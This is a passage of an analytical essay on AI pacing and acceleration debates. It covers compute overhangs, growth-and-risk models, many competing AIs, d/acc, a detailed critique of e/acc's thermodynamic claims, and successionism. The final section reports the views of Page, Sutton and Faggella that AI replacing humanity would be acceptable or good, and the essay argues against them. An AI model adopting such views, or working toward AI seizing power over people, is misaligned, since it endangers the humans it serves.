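On 30 November, Amodei followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

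Critics distrust the companies that have endorsed pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks commercial competition is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the winning company decide how fast everyone should go. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the leading companies may be sincere but notes that a slower pace would also benefit them strategically. The LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, would ignore whatever the companies say about risk, and complains that they have kept releasing stronger models since endorsing pacing.

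The complaint is fair, but this behaviour does not show that the companies are lying. A country in the table that preferred 54 to 30 would also ask for a mutual slowdown and keep racing until it got one, so good intentions are not enough to stop a company from racing.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

A compute overhang is a gap between the computing power that AI developers could use and the amount they are using. Some people oppose a pause in AI development because it would create one:

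1. While developers pause, manufacturers keep making chips.
2. When the pause ends, developers can use all the new chips at once.
3. AI then improves in a sudden jump instead of small steps, so people have less chance to learn from each step.
4. So it is safer to keep going.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the idea in February 2023 to argue that AGI would be safer if it came soon and then improved slowly. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* also includes the argument, listing the claims that faster work makes progress smoother and that speeding up now might force slower progress later.

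The jump could be large. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total in use grew at the same rate during a three-year pause, it would be about 16 times as large at the end (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). Without the pause, developers would get the same increase spread over three years and many models.

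All this assumes that the pause applies to AI developers but not to chip production. If governments also stopped the production of new AI chips, the total would not grow, and the factor of 16 would become 1. Even if chip production were allowed to continue, a pause would probably slow its growth, because companies buy many of these chips to build and sell better AI. If growth fell to 1.3-fold a year, the total after three years would be only 2.2 times as large. Faster AI development increases chip production, since revenue from successful products pays for more chips. In early 2024, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman himself was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would make a later overhang bigger.

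A defender can reply that knowledge accumulates too. Researchers might invent more efficient algorithms during the pause, which would let developers do more with the same chips once it ended. This is a problem for any pause that covers only the largest training runs, though researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a government could limit access to those chips.

A regulator could avoid a jump by ending the pause gradually. For example, it could let the largest training runs grow 2.5-fold every six months, and three such steps would use up the overhang in a year and a half. However, a pause might end because a country cheats or a new government abandons it, and then nobody would control how fast training runs grew. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers pacing, by which he means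 choosing how fast AI develops according to how well people are coping, but admits that no one yet knows what it would mean in practice.

One of the more concrete proposals would itself leave an overhang. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their chips, under independent audit, and to move most of them from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. Their example company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. If a 15% cap on that share ended suddenly, the company could immediately increase its computing power for that research more than fourfold without buying more chips. After a year of 2.5-fold growth, the increase would be nearly elevenfold. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to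 set up something more lasting. The overhang is a good reason for governments not to let the cap lapse without a replacement, but a weak reason to oppose the cap itself.

### Getting rich enough to be safe

Aschenbrenner had made a more abstract case for speed in a 2020 paper, "Existential Risk and Growth", which is about economic growth in general. Like Charles Jones, he assumes that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so he expects richer societies to spend a larger share of their resources on safety.

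In his model, a society divides its workers and scientists between making consumer goods and making the world safer. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

*δ* × *C*<sup>*ε*</sup> / *H*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety and *δ* is a constant. The exponents measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety lowers it. If both are 1, a society that triples its consumption and doubles its safety faces one and a half times the risk. If it later triples its consumption again but produces ten times as much safety, the risk falls to less than a third of that.

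With moderate values for the exponents, the risk rises at first and later falls. Aschenbrenner suggests that we may be near the peak, in a "time of perils" when we can already destroy ourselves but are not yet willing to spend much to avoid it. Faster growth raises the risk in the short run but gets people past the peak sooner. If *ε* is much larger than *β*, though, safety never catches up and a catastrophe is inevitable.

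Suppose the dangerous period lasts 50 years with a 1% risk each year. Humanity has a 61% chance of getting through it. Halving the period to 25 years raises the chance to 78%, and hurrying would still be worthwhile if it raised the yearly risk to 1.5%.

This argument works for dangers that persist from year to year, such as large nuclear arsenals. But some dangers come from each new step in development. If getting through the period means making 40 inventions, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of survival is 67% whether they take 50 years or 25. If rushing doubles the risk of each invention, the chance of survival falls to 45%. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell made a related distinction in a 2024 version of the paper. They still argued that acceleration typically lowers total risk, but allowed for exceptions when policy fails or when acceleration itself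 adds to the total.

The risk from superintelligence seems to come more from the transition to it than from the time spent waiting for it. A defender of faster development could answer that superintelligence might end other dangers, for instance by preventing nuclear war. That is a good reason to want it eventually, but probably not to rush. If the yearly risk from other causes is small, waiting even decades for a safer launch can be worthwhile, as in the impersonal version of Bostrom's timing model.

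I also doubt that growth from AI would pay for enough safety. In the model, society sets its safety spending to benefit everyone, whereas a company that spends money on safety gets only a small share of the benefit and may lose customers to a rival. Amodei complained in January that there was so much money in AI, trillions of dollars a year, that even the simplest safety measures were struggling in American politics. If he is right, getting richer has made people less willing to pay for safety, at least for now. A society that wants to be richer before it faces superintelligence can instead build houses and power stations, or make better use of the AI it already has.

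### Many AIs instead of one

Someone who distrusts every possible winner might prefer a race that nobody wins. When Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015, they said that the best protection against a bad AI was to give powerful AI to as many people as possible. Altman compared this to the way most people are decent and together can contain the few who are not. Opponents of regulation have since used similar reasoning:

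1. Any AI might have bad goals, and so might any owner.
2. If one AI is far more powerful than the rest, nobody can stop it.
3. If many AIs are about equally powerful, the others can stop one that attacks.
4. Licences, pauses and secrecy leave powerful AI to a few governments and companies.
5. So it is safer to let everyone build and share it.

The worry about concentration is a good one, and some supporters of pacing accept it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that surviving rapid AI progress requires letting some group of people steer parts of humanity's future. He agrees there are reasons to worry about this and concludes that people should look for the best way to do it.

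With more AIs, there are also more that could go wrong. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, each with a 1% chance of launching a catastrophic attack in a given year. If nothing stops them, the chance of at least one attack is 63%, compared with 1% for a single AI. The 100 are safer than the one only if defenders stop more than about 99% of attacks. They might manage that against hackers, because they can copy a repair to every computer within hours. They seem much less likely to manage it against a new disease, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The comparison leaves out one point in favor of competition, which is that an AI or an owner without rivals may be more tempted to seize power. It also leaves out a point against competition, which is that AIs that learned from the same data by the same methods could share a fault and fail together, so the other 99 couldn't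 help.

Amodei shares the view that only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, but he thinks a balance of power among governments would not protect people from their own governments. The world might split into several blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for the others to conquer and each using AI to repress its own people.

Speed could also destroy the balance. Suppose one company is six months ahead of the next. If AI capabilities double every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and the rival might still be able to check it. If capabilities double every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. Someone who relies on competition for safety therefore has reason to want AI to spread widely but improve slowly enough for others to keep up.

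### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also fears concentrated power, but he wants to accelerate technology selectively. In "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps against airborne diseases, software that a computer can prove secure, and tools that help readers spot false claims. He thinks free societies do better where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

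Better defences address the weak point in the argument for many AIs. If 100 AIs are safe only when defenders stop 99% of attacks, improving those defences may do more good than adding another AI or having only one.

The usual objection is that the same discovery often helps both attackers and defenders. A program that finds weaknesses in software is useful to the company that wants to fix them and to the thief who wants to break in. Buterin's category still makes sense for air filters, which are very hard to use as weapons. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because people have to install filters in millions of buildings, while someone with access to a dangerous AI can copy it in an afternoon. Faster AI development might help engineers design better filters, but it would not speed up their installation.

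Buterin seems to accept that defence may need more time. In January 2025, he suggested making people legally liable for harm done by AI and, if that was not enough, giving international bodies the power to cut the world's available computing power for AI by 90–99% for a year or two. This is an unusual proposal for an accelerationist, but it follows from his reasoning. If safety depends on defence staying ahead of attack, people can improve their chances by slowing attack as well as by speeding up defence.

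### Slow is fast

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) starts from the accelerationists' aim but argues for slower development. He published the essay in his newsletter on 13 September 2026, at about the same time as Amodei's first call for pacing, and the technology publisher O'Reilly reissued it nine days later. His thesis is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts the military saying "slow is smooth, smooth is fast", which means that a soldier who hurries will fumble and lose more time than he saves. Rao has not converted to the safety movement. Later that month he published an attack on effective altruists' approach to AI safety, subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

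An example shows how slower development could bring AGI sooner. Suppose companies could build AGI in five years at full speed, but with a 50% chance of an accident that frightens governments into a ten-year ban. AGI would then take ten years on average. If a slower pace took seven years and lowered the chance of a ban to 10%, the average would be eight. Someone who wanted AGI only to help sick patients should then choose the slower pace. The history of nuclear power gives this argument some support, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped turn voters and governments against new reactors for decades.

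An accelerationist could reply that accidents don't always lead to bans, and that temporary rules tend to stay. If the chance of a ban at full speed were only 20%, the average would be seven years and full speed would be the better choice. Pacing could also turn into the ban it was supposed to prevent, particularly if officials got blamed for every accident but got no credit for a cure that arrived early. But these are disagreements about how governments behave, and an accelerationist who loses them can still want AGI as soon as possible.

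## Effective accelerationism and the appeal to thermodynamics

The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, thought the case for faster AI development followed from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Their argument doesn't depend on saving patients or on anything else that people happen to want.

### A movement from Twitter

In May 2022 someone using the name Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism" on Twitter. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several readers asked what effective accelerationism (e/acc) was, and he later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. Also in May, he and three other pseudonymous writers (bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle) explained the idea in a newsletter that grew out of their long audio discussions on Twitter.

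In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In July 2026 Verdon told the physicist Steve Hsu, in the Manifold interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, that he had felt watched at Google and wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status. He said the pseudonym was good cover because readers would connect him with Amazon. He also played Jezos as a character, taking the position opposite to the AI safety movement's to create a counterweight, because social media rewarded extreme opinions. His posts are therefore a poor guide to what he believes, and it is fairer to judge him on his longer statements.

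In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes Verdon as saying that "effective", a word borrowed from effective altruism, means finding the actions that do most to expand civilisation. Torres calls the quarrel between e/acc and the effective altruists who focus on the far future a family dispute, since both want civilisation to spread through space. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AGI is and about what to maximise, which is roughly the amount of well-being for the effective altruists and closer to the amount of energy used for Verdon.

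### The doctrine

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the fullest early statement of the theory. Verdon wrote it during his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, a company that designs computer chips. The text is a list of short notes, and its main argument is roughly this:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
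2. Living things do this well, and they do more of it when they make copies of themselves.
3. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so the same tendency favours intelligence.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the useful ones.
5. So the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, which will eventually need minds that do not depend on biology.
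6. So people should help the process along instead of trying to slow it down.

The claim about capitalism comes from Nick Land, whom the notes credit. The notes call the whole tendency the "will of the universe". Verdon has also described it in religious terms. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he said that e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

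### Entropy and free energy

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to us. If you toss ten coins, only one arrangement gives ten heads, but 252 arrangements give five heads and five tails, so an even split has higher entropy. If you keep shaking a tray of coins that starts with all heads, the coins will soon be mixed and will hardly ever return to all heads. Even a cup of tea has so many molecules that "hardly ever" becomes "never" for practical purposes. This is the reasoning behind the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

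Entropy can fall in one place if it rises by at least as much somewhere else. A freezer turns water into ice, which is more orderly, but it warms the kitchen.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. A bath of water at room temperature contains far more energy than a torch battery, but it cannot light a bulb. At a fixed temperature, free energy equals energy minus temperature times entropy. Dissipating free energy means turning it into heat that can do no more work, as a torch does when it drains its battery.

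The Earth gets most of its free energy from sunlight. It sends about as much energy back into space as it receives, but as infrared light, with about 20 lower-energy photons leaving for every one that arrives. This raises the entropy of the universe, and plants and animals live off this flow of energy. Life is therefore consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, but the law doesn't require it, because sunlight would also turn into waste heat on a lifeless planet.

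### What England showed

The physicist Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to say something more definite about life, using a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. If a small system gives off heat *q* to surroundings at temperature *T*, that sequence of events is e<sup>*q*/*kT*</sup> times as likely to happen from its starting point as the exact reverse is from its end point, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *q* is ten times *kT*, the ratio is about 22,000.

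This is probably why Jezos and bayeslord wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. They attributed the claim to the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines three separate results. But the ratio compares a process with its own reversal, not with other possible outcomes. For example, a landslide gives off a great deal of heat, which is why the rocks never slide back uphill, but that heat can't be used to predict whether a landslide will happen.

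England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, used this kind of reasoning to find the least heat that something must give off when it copies itself in surroundings at a steady temperature. A cell can divide into two, but nobody sees two cells turn back into one and a supply of food. As *Origins of Life* (2017) explains, the harder a process is to reverse, the more entropy it has to produce. England's formula for a simple replicator is

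*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*),

where *s* is the total entropy produced per copy (in units of *k*), *g* is the rate of copying and *δ* is the rate at which copies turn back into their ingredients. If a molecule copies itself once an hour and falls apart once in a million hours, *s* must be at least 13.8. If it is a thousand times as durable, the minimum rises to 20.7.

The formula sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must give off, but giving off more doesn't necessarily make it grow faster. A car needs a certain amount of fuel to climb a hill, but leaking extra fuel doesn't make it climb faster. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which takes England's physics seriously and derives his result differently, gives as one consequence that a replicator that gives off more heat "has the potential to grow faster", which leaves open whether it does.

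*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that England's minimum dissipation does not apply to replicators, because his formula treats copying and falling apart as if one undid the other. When a molecule makes a copy, one molecule becomes two, so the exact reverse would turn two into one. A single molecule falling apart is the reverse of a different reaction, in which the ingredients assemble without a parent. If this objection is right, dissipation still limits how far each reaction can run in one direction, but not in the simple way that England's formula suggests.

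"Dissipative adaptation", the idea that e/acc relies on most, came a little later. It concerns matter continually driven by an outside force, such as a mixture of particles under a flickering light. Some arrangements of the particles absorb enough energy from the light to get over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then lose that energy as heat, they cannot easily get back. Over time, the mixture may therefore drift into arrangements that it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy, so that it looks adapted to the light. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and his co-authors, argues that a driven system "can favor" organised states that form in this way.

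The word "can" is important because the outcome also depends on how much energy each arrangement stores and how easily the system can reach it. The theory concerns the energy a system dissipated on its way to an arrangement, not how much it will dissipate once there. For example, a wine glass can absorb energy from a singer's voice until it shatters, but afterwards the pieces absorb hardly any. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) notes that driven systems can end up in states that absorb less work than earlier ones did. England wrote in 2015, in a passage quoted under the forum post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

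England's work gives some support to the claim that energy flows can push matter into organised forms. It does not show that matter in general moves towards the greatest possible dissipation, and it does not deal with AI companies.

### From bacteria to capitalism

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* presents evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation. But natural selection favours whatever leaves the most surviving descendants, which often means using less energy. Some fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, since eyes and the brain tissue that serves them use a lot of energy. Intelligence also uses a lot of energy. It has greatly benefited humans, but most living things have no brain, and bacteria have done well without one for more than three billion years.

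Markets also reward using less energy. If two steelworks make the same steel and one uses half the energy, that one can charge less and take the other's customers. Cheaper steel may lead people to buy more of it, so total energy use can still rise, and worldwide it has. But the United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its economy had grown by more than half. This is partly because Americans now import goods they used to make. Even so, a trend that a large economy can depart from for two decades does not look like a law of physics.

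The notes also appeal to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave two, for an average of 1.5. In the next generation, two-thirds of the bacteria are the kind that leaves two, and the average rises to 1.67. If all the bacteria had left the same number, selection would not have raised the average. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike.

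This is a reasonable point about ordinary products. A hundred bakeries will probably discover better bread than one, and the bad loaves do little harm. But selection needs a population in which some members fail and others carry on, and there is only one human civilisation. On Manifold, Hsu said that critics would accept as much variety as possible provided the chance of a disaster for humanity stayed low. Verdon answered that they can't make that trade, because disruptive innovation comes from the rare extreme events they want to prevent. Yet drug companies routinely make a similar trade when they try thousands of molecules in dishes and animals but give only a few to people.

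### The choice of measure

If the universe favoured whatever dissipates the most energy in total, it would favour stars over life. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, a few trillion times as much as all life on Earth.

A defender can compare heat output per kilogram. The Sun releases about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a 70-kilogram person who gives off 100 watts releases about 1.4, roughly 7,000 times as much. But a full electric kettle that weighs three kilograms and draws 3,000 watts releases 1,000 watts per kilogram, about 700 times as much as the person. Ranking by the share of available sunlight turned into heat puts the Moon above the Earth. The Moon absorbs almost 90% of the sunlight that reaches it, while the Earth absorbs about 70%, mainly because clouds reflect the rest.

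A defender could reply that a kettle does not maintain itself or make more kettles. A wildfire comes closer to doing both, since it spreads, dries out its next fuel and releases energy rapidly. The defender might then require that the process last, which would exclude wildfires because they soon run out of forest, but bacteria would meet that condition extremely well. Further conditions could exclude everything except intelligent civilisations, but they would come from a prior belief that intelligence matters, not from thermodynamics.

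Verdon's usual measure is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations that might be sending signals into space. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a type 2 civilisation all the energy of its star, and a type 3 civilisation all the energy of its galaxy. A later version by the astronomer Carl Sagan gives decimal places:

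*K* = (log<sub>10</sub> *P* − 6)/10,

where *P* is the civilisation's power use in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, so it is at about 0.73. If its energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in a little over 1,000 years.

On Manifold, Verdon advised a confused young engineer to look for whatever work would do the most to move civilisation up this scale. The scale is a fairly good indicator of what a civilisation can do, but it makes a poor goal, because a government could raise humanity's score by running electric heaters in an empty desert, and insulating houses would lower it.

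Verdon's work at Extropic, which is trying to get 10,000 times as much intelligence from each watt, suggests that he does not really want to maximise energy use. A civilisation that used 1,000 units of power on today's chips would be 0.3 higher on the Kardashev scale than one that used a single unit on chips 10,000 times as efficient, but it would do only a tenth as much thinking. Verdon says the ultimate good is total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying watts by intelligence per watt. By that measure the second civilisation is better, and dissipating energy is only one way to get more intelligence.

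### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Truthdig accuses e/acc of this mistake. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same objection with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor says the universe wills her to die and return her nutrients to the soil, and he spends the appointment describing how nitrogen moves through an ecosystem. What he says about nitrogen may be correct, but it gives her no reason to go without treatment.

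The "will of the universe" is an especially awkward guide because, if entropy keeps rising, the universe will eventually run out of free energy and nothing will be able to live. Anyone who wanted to serve the second law for its own sake would have to welcome that outcome. A defender can reply that stars are burning their fuel anyway, so a civilisation that captures starlight hardly brings the end any nearer. That's true, but it is a reason to use the energy for something worthwhile, and we can't work out what is worthwhile from the second law.

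Supporters have a few ways to fill the gap. For example, a poster in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports hearing them argue that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But people can have good reasons to delay what they cannot prevent, as they do with death.

Verdon gave another answer on Manifold, that accelerationists have a literal evolutionary advantage. He argued that they build useful things and the world rewards them, so their ideas and genes are more likely to survive. People who fear AI and retreat to a shed in the middle of nowhere, he said, select themselves out.

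The Amish are a problem for this theory. They restrict their use of modern technology, yet their population doubles roughly every 20 years because they have large families, while the birth rate in most rich countries is too low to keep the population steady. Hsu mentioned them in the interview as an option for people who want to be left behind. Ideas can spread without children, and the Amish depend on other people's technology for some things, such as hospitals. But even if accelerationist values were certain to spread, that would not make them good, since harmful things such as influenza also spread.

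The simplest repair is to add the premise that intelligence and life are valuable and that more of them is better. This gives the argument a proper moral starting point, and many people would accept some version of the premise. But physics can then only help people work out how to get what they value, and it can't show that they should risk human lives to get more of it.

### Why the universe would need help

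An e/acc manifesto quoted by Studio Dirt says that technocapital, meaning technology and capital as a single growing system, "cannot be stopped". Verdon likewise told Hsu that progress was inevitable and that nobody could stop it. Yet in the same interview he said that his movement had kept governments from over-regulating AI, at least for now, and that things would have gone badly if nobody had. He also warned that people who keep thinking about an AI catastrophe make one more likely, a version of Land's hyperstition. If opponents can hold progress back, it is not inevitable, and the Cathedral posed the same difficulty for Land.

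His motto, "accelerate or die", suggests a better reading, in which progress may be inevitable somewhere but a particular country or species can still miss out. Hsu imagined a world in which only half the countries slow AI down, and he expected the other half to dominate. That could well happen, but this is the familiar argument about races. It depends on what rivals do and whether anyone can control the technology, and entropy doesn't help answer either question.

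Verdon also calls life an extremely rare and precious state of matter. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the universe exponentially favours it, since one would expect to find a strongly favoured arrangement in more than one place. If life is that rare, people have a reason to help it survive, but also a reason not to risk the only example they know of.

He gives one good example of how technology could protect life. A civilisation that keeps advancing can deflect a large asteroid, against which a stagnant one may have no defence. But asteroids big enough to threaten humanity strike so rarely that waiting a few more decades for AGI adds almost nothing to the danger, and NASA has already changed a small asteroid's orbit without superintelligence, by crashing a spacecraft into it in 2022.

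### Verdon's restatement

By 2026 Verdon was putting less weight on dissipation and more on persistence, or how long something keeps itself going. The argument he gave on Manifold is the best version of the doctrine so far:

1. Anything that persists in a changing world has to predict its surroundings and capture free energy.
2. Pleasure and pain evolved as rough signals of whether a creature is likely to persist.
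3. Maximising a rough signal leads to bad results, such as drug addiction and slot machines.
4. So people should maximise persistence itself, and they can measure progress towards it by the free energy they capture.

The premise about prediction draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston and is plausible, since a squirrel that did not anticipate winter would starve. But Friston's theory says that organisms *minimise* free energy, which in his theory means roughly how badly their expectations fit what they sense. A person can lower it by sitting in a dark, quiet room where nothing surprising happens. Friston's free energy is a different quantity from the free energy in food or petrol. Verdon says only that the two are correlated, and he is working with some of Friston's colleagues on papers that would make the connection precise.

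Verdon is right that a life spent maximising pleasure might be a poor one, and many philosophers outside e/acc agree. But it doesn't follow that pleasure and pain matter only as signals. Giving morphine to a woman who will die within the week does nothing for her survival or her genes' survival. By Verdon's measure her relief has no value, and if so, the measure is wrong. The measure is also a rough signal itself, as the heaters in the desert show.

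Verdon compares critics who want to put human concerns first to people who attacked Galileo for denying that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. But a person could accept Galileo's discovery about the Earth's position without caring any less about the people who live on it. Verdon also hopes that humans and machines will benefit each other, and he argues that AI could give people longer and healthier lives. Those are good reasons to want AI, but they are based on human welfare, which his theory was supposed to replace.

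### Supporters who do without the physics

Many people who put "e/acc" in their online profiles never relied on thermodynamics. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, described himself as a moderate Democrat in a post quoted by Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). He said that the movement was nonpartisan, its core was technological optimism, and it wanted as much "human abundance" as possible. The New Atlantis quotes an anonymous supporter who urged people to build something difficult, whether a family or a spaceship, for those who come next. Others accept both the physics and the libertarian politics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* endorses both, and finds in them much of what people used to discuss on the Extropians' mailing lists.

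The difference affects which evidence would give each group reason to change its mind. Tan would have no reason to change his if England turned out to be wrong about everything. He would have a very good reason if AI made most people poorer, while someone who only wanted civilisation to use more energy might not.

Even *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes an argument about markets that does not depend on physics. Officials who try to direct a complicated economy rely on simple models and incomplete information, which becomes less accurate as it passes up the hierarchy. If someone corrupts the people at the top, the whole system goes wrong. Competing companies can try many approaches at once and drop the ones that fail. Economists have made similar points about central planning for a century, and the record of planned economies supports them.

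Verdon used to want no centralisation at all, but he told Manifold that some balance was important. He thinks governments should make only a few broad choices, as a central bank does when it sets an interest rate, because little information reaches the top. He could imagine some regulation of AI along those lines, though he prefers none until people understand the technology better.

This is a serious argument against detailed rules, such as one that told companies how to design their models. It is weaker against a simple limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, which is about as close to an interest rate as AI policy is likely to get. A market also corrects only the mistakes that cost the company money. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord's view that making AI reliable is valuable work. Customers will pay for a system that does what they ask, but they are less likely to pay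 extra to lower a small risk that it will kill strangers.

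## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) disagree about whether people need to stay in charge. Garry Tan wants human abundance, but Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes Guillaume Verdon as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the name "successionism" for the view that it would be good, or should be welcomed, if AI replaced humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The idea is older than the name. Moravec looked forward to something like it in the 1980s, and Yudkowsky's Shiva-Singularity was an unusually grim version.

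Some successionists think replacing humanity with AI would be good in itself, and some think it would be good only if the successor deserved it. Others think it would be no worse than the changes every generation already accepts, and still others see it as a loss that people should accept gracefully.

"Replacement" is also ambiguous. People could hand the government over to AI and live comfortably under it, or they could die out and leave only the machines. An AI that nobody can bribe might run a tax office better than people do, but that isn't a reason for humanity to die out.

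### The next step for the universe

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page argued about AI with Elon Musk at a party in California. The physicist Max Tegmark was there and described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Tegmark, Page believed that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk asked how Page could be so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "speciesist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

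The phrase "natural and desirable next step" is Tegmark's summary of Page's view, though writers often quote it as Page's own. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Most of what outsiders know about his view comes from Tegmark and from Musk, who later founded AI companies that compete with Google. In Tegmark's version, Page also expected free digital minds to turn out well. He might not have welcomed them if he had expected them to be cruel.

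Richard Sutton has publicly defended succession. According to Jacobin, he said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he wrote that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and that in that case people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

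Sutton explained the pride to Patel by asking people to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. He thinks the universe has gone through four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things that it designs. People can already make intelligent beings by having children, but they do so without understanding how intelligence works. Designed minds could design other minds and change them much faster. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard these minds as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified.

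But the universe has no point of view, so the ranking of the stages is Sutton's own, and a later stage isn't better just because it comes later. Patel objected that kinship isn't enough to justify handing over power either. The Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving them power. Sutton answered that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. He added that people should not feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. A bad situation is a reason to look for improvements, but people should still check whether a proposed change would be one.

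Sutton's position may be milder than it sounds. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes him as saying that human extinction would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Because his claim is conditional, he needs to explain what makes one universe better than another and how a successor would have to behave to bring about the better one.

### Worthy successors

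Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, has described what humanity's successor should be like. He told Sutner and Ajao, hosts of the podcast *Targeting AI*, that a post-human intelligence could carry on "the torch of life" by populating galaxies. They also quote his written definition of a worthy successor as a being that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value".

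In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella described consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He asked why people should tie their morality forever to human chromosomes if AI could carry the flame much further. The audience applauded loudly.

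Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should find a way to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, with only a select group of people making the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. That would be little comfort to the people who died, just as a Roman facing execution would have taken little comfort from knowing that the spirit of Rome would live on in Latin textbooks.

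Vox calls successionism highly influential and not a fringe view. The symposium is weak evidence of how many people hold it, because people attend events for different reasons. The former congressman Brad Carson, for example, went to argue that AI should remain a tool, though Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, thinks the believers are few but hold very influential positions. According to AI Frontiers, Critch has guessed that roughly 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they believe machines will be morally better than people, and another 5% because they believe machines will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates and could easily be several times too high or too low. Even a few per cent would matter if they included the people who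 decide what to build.

### Values that drift anyway

The economist Robin Hanson defends a different view, which he set out in a 2023 article for *Quillette*, "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", and on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. His reasoning is roughly this:

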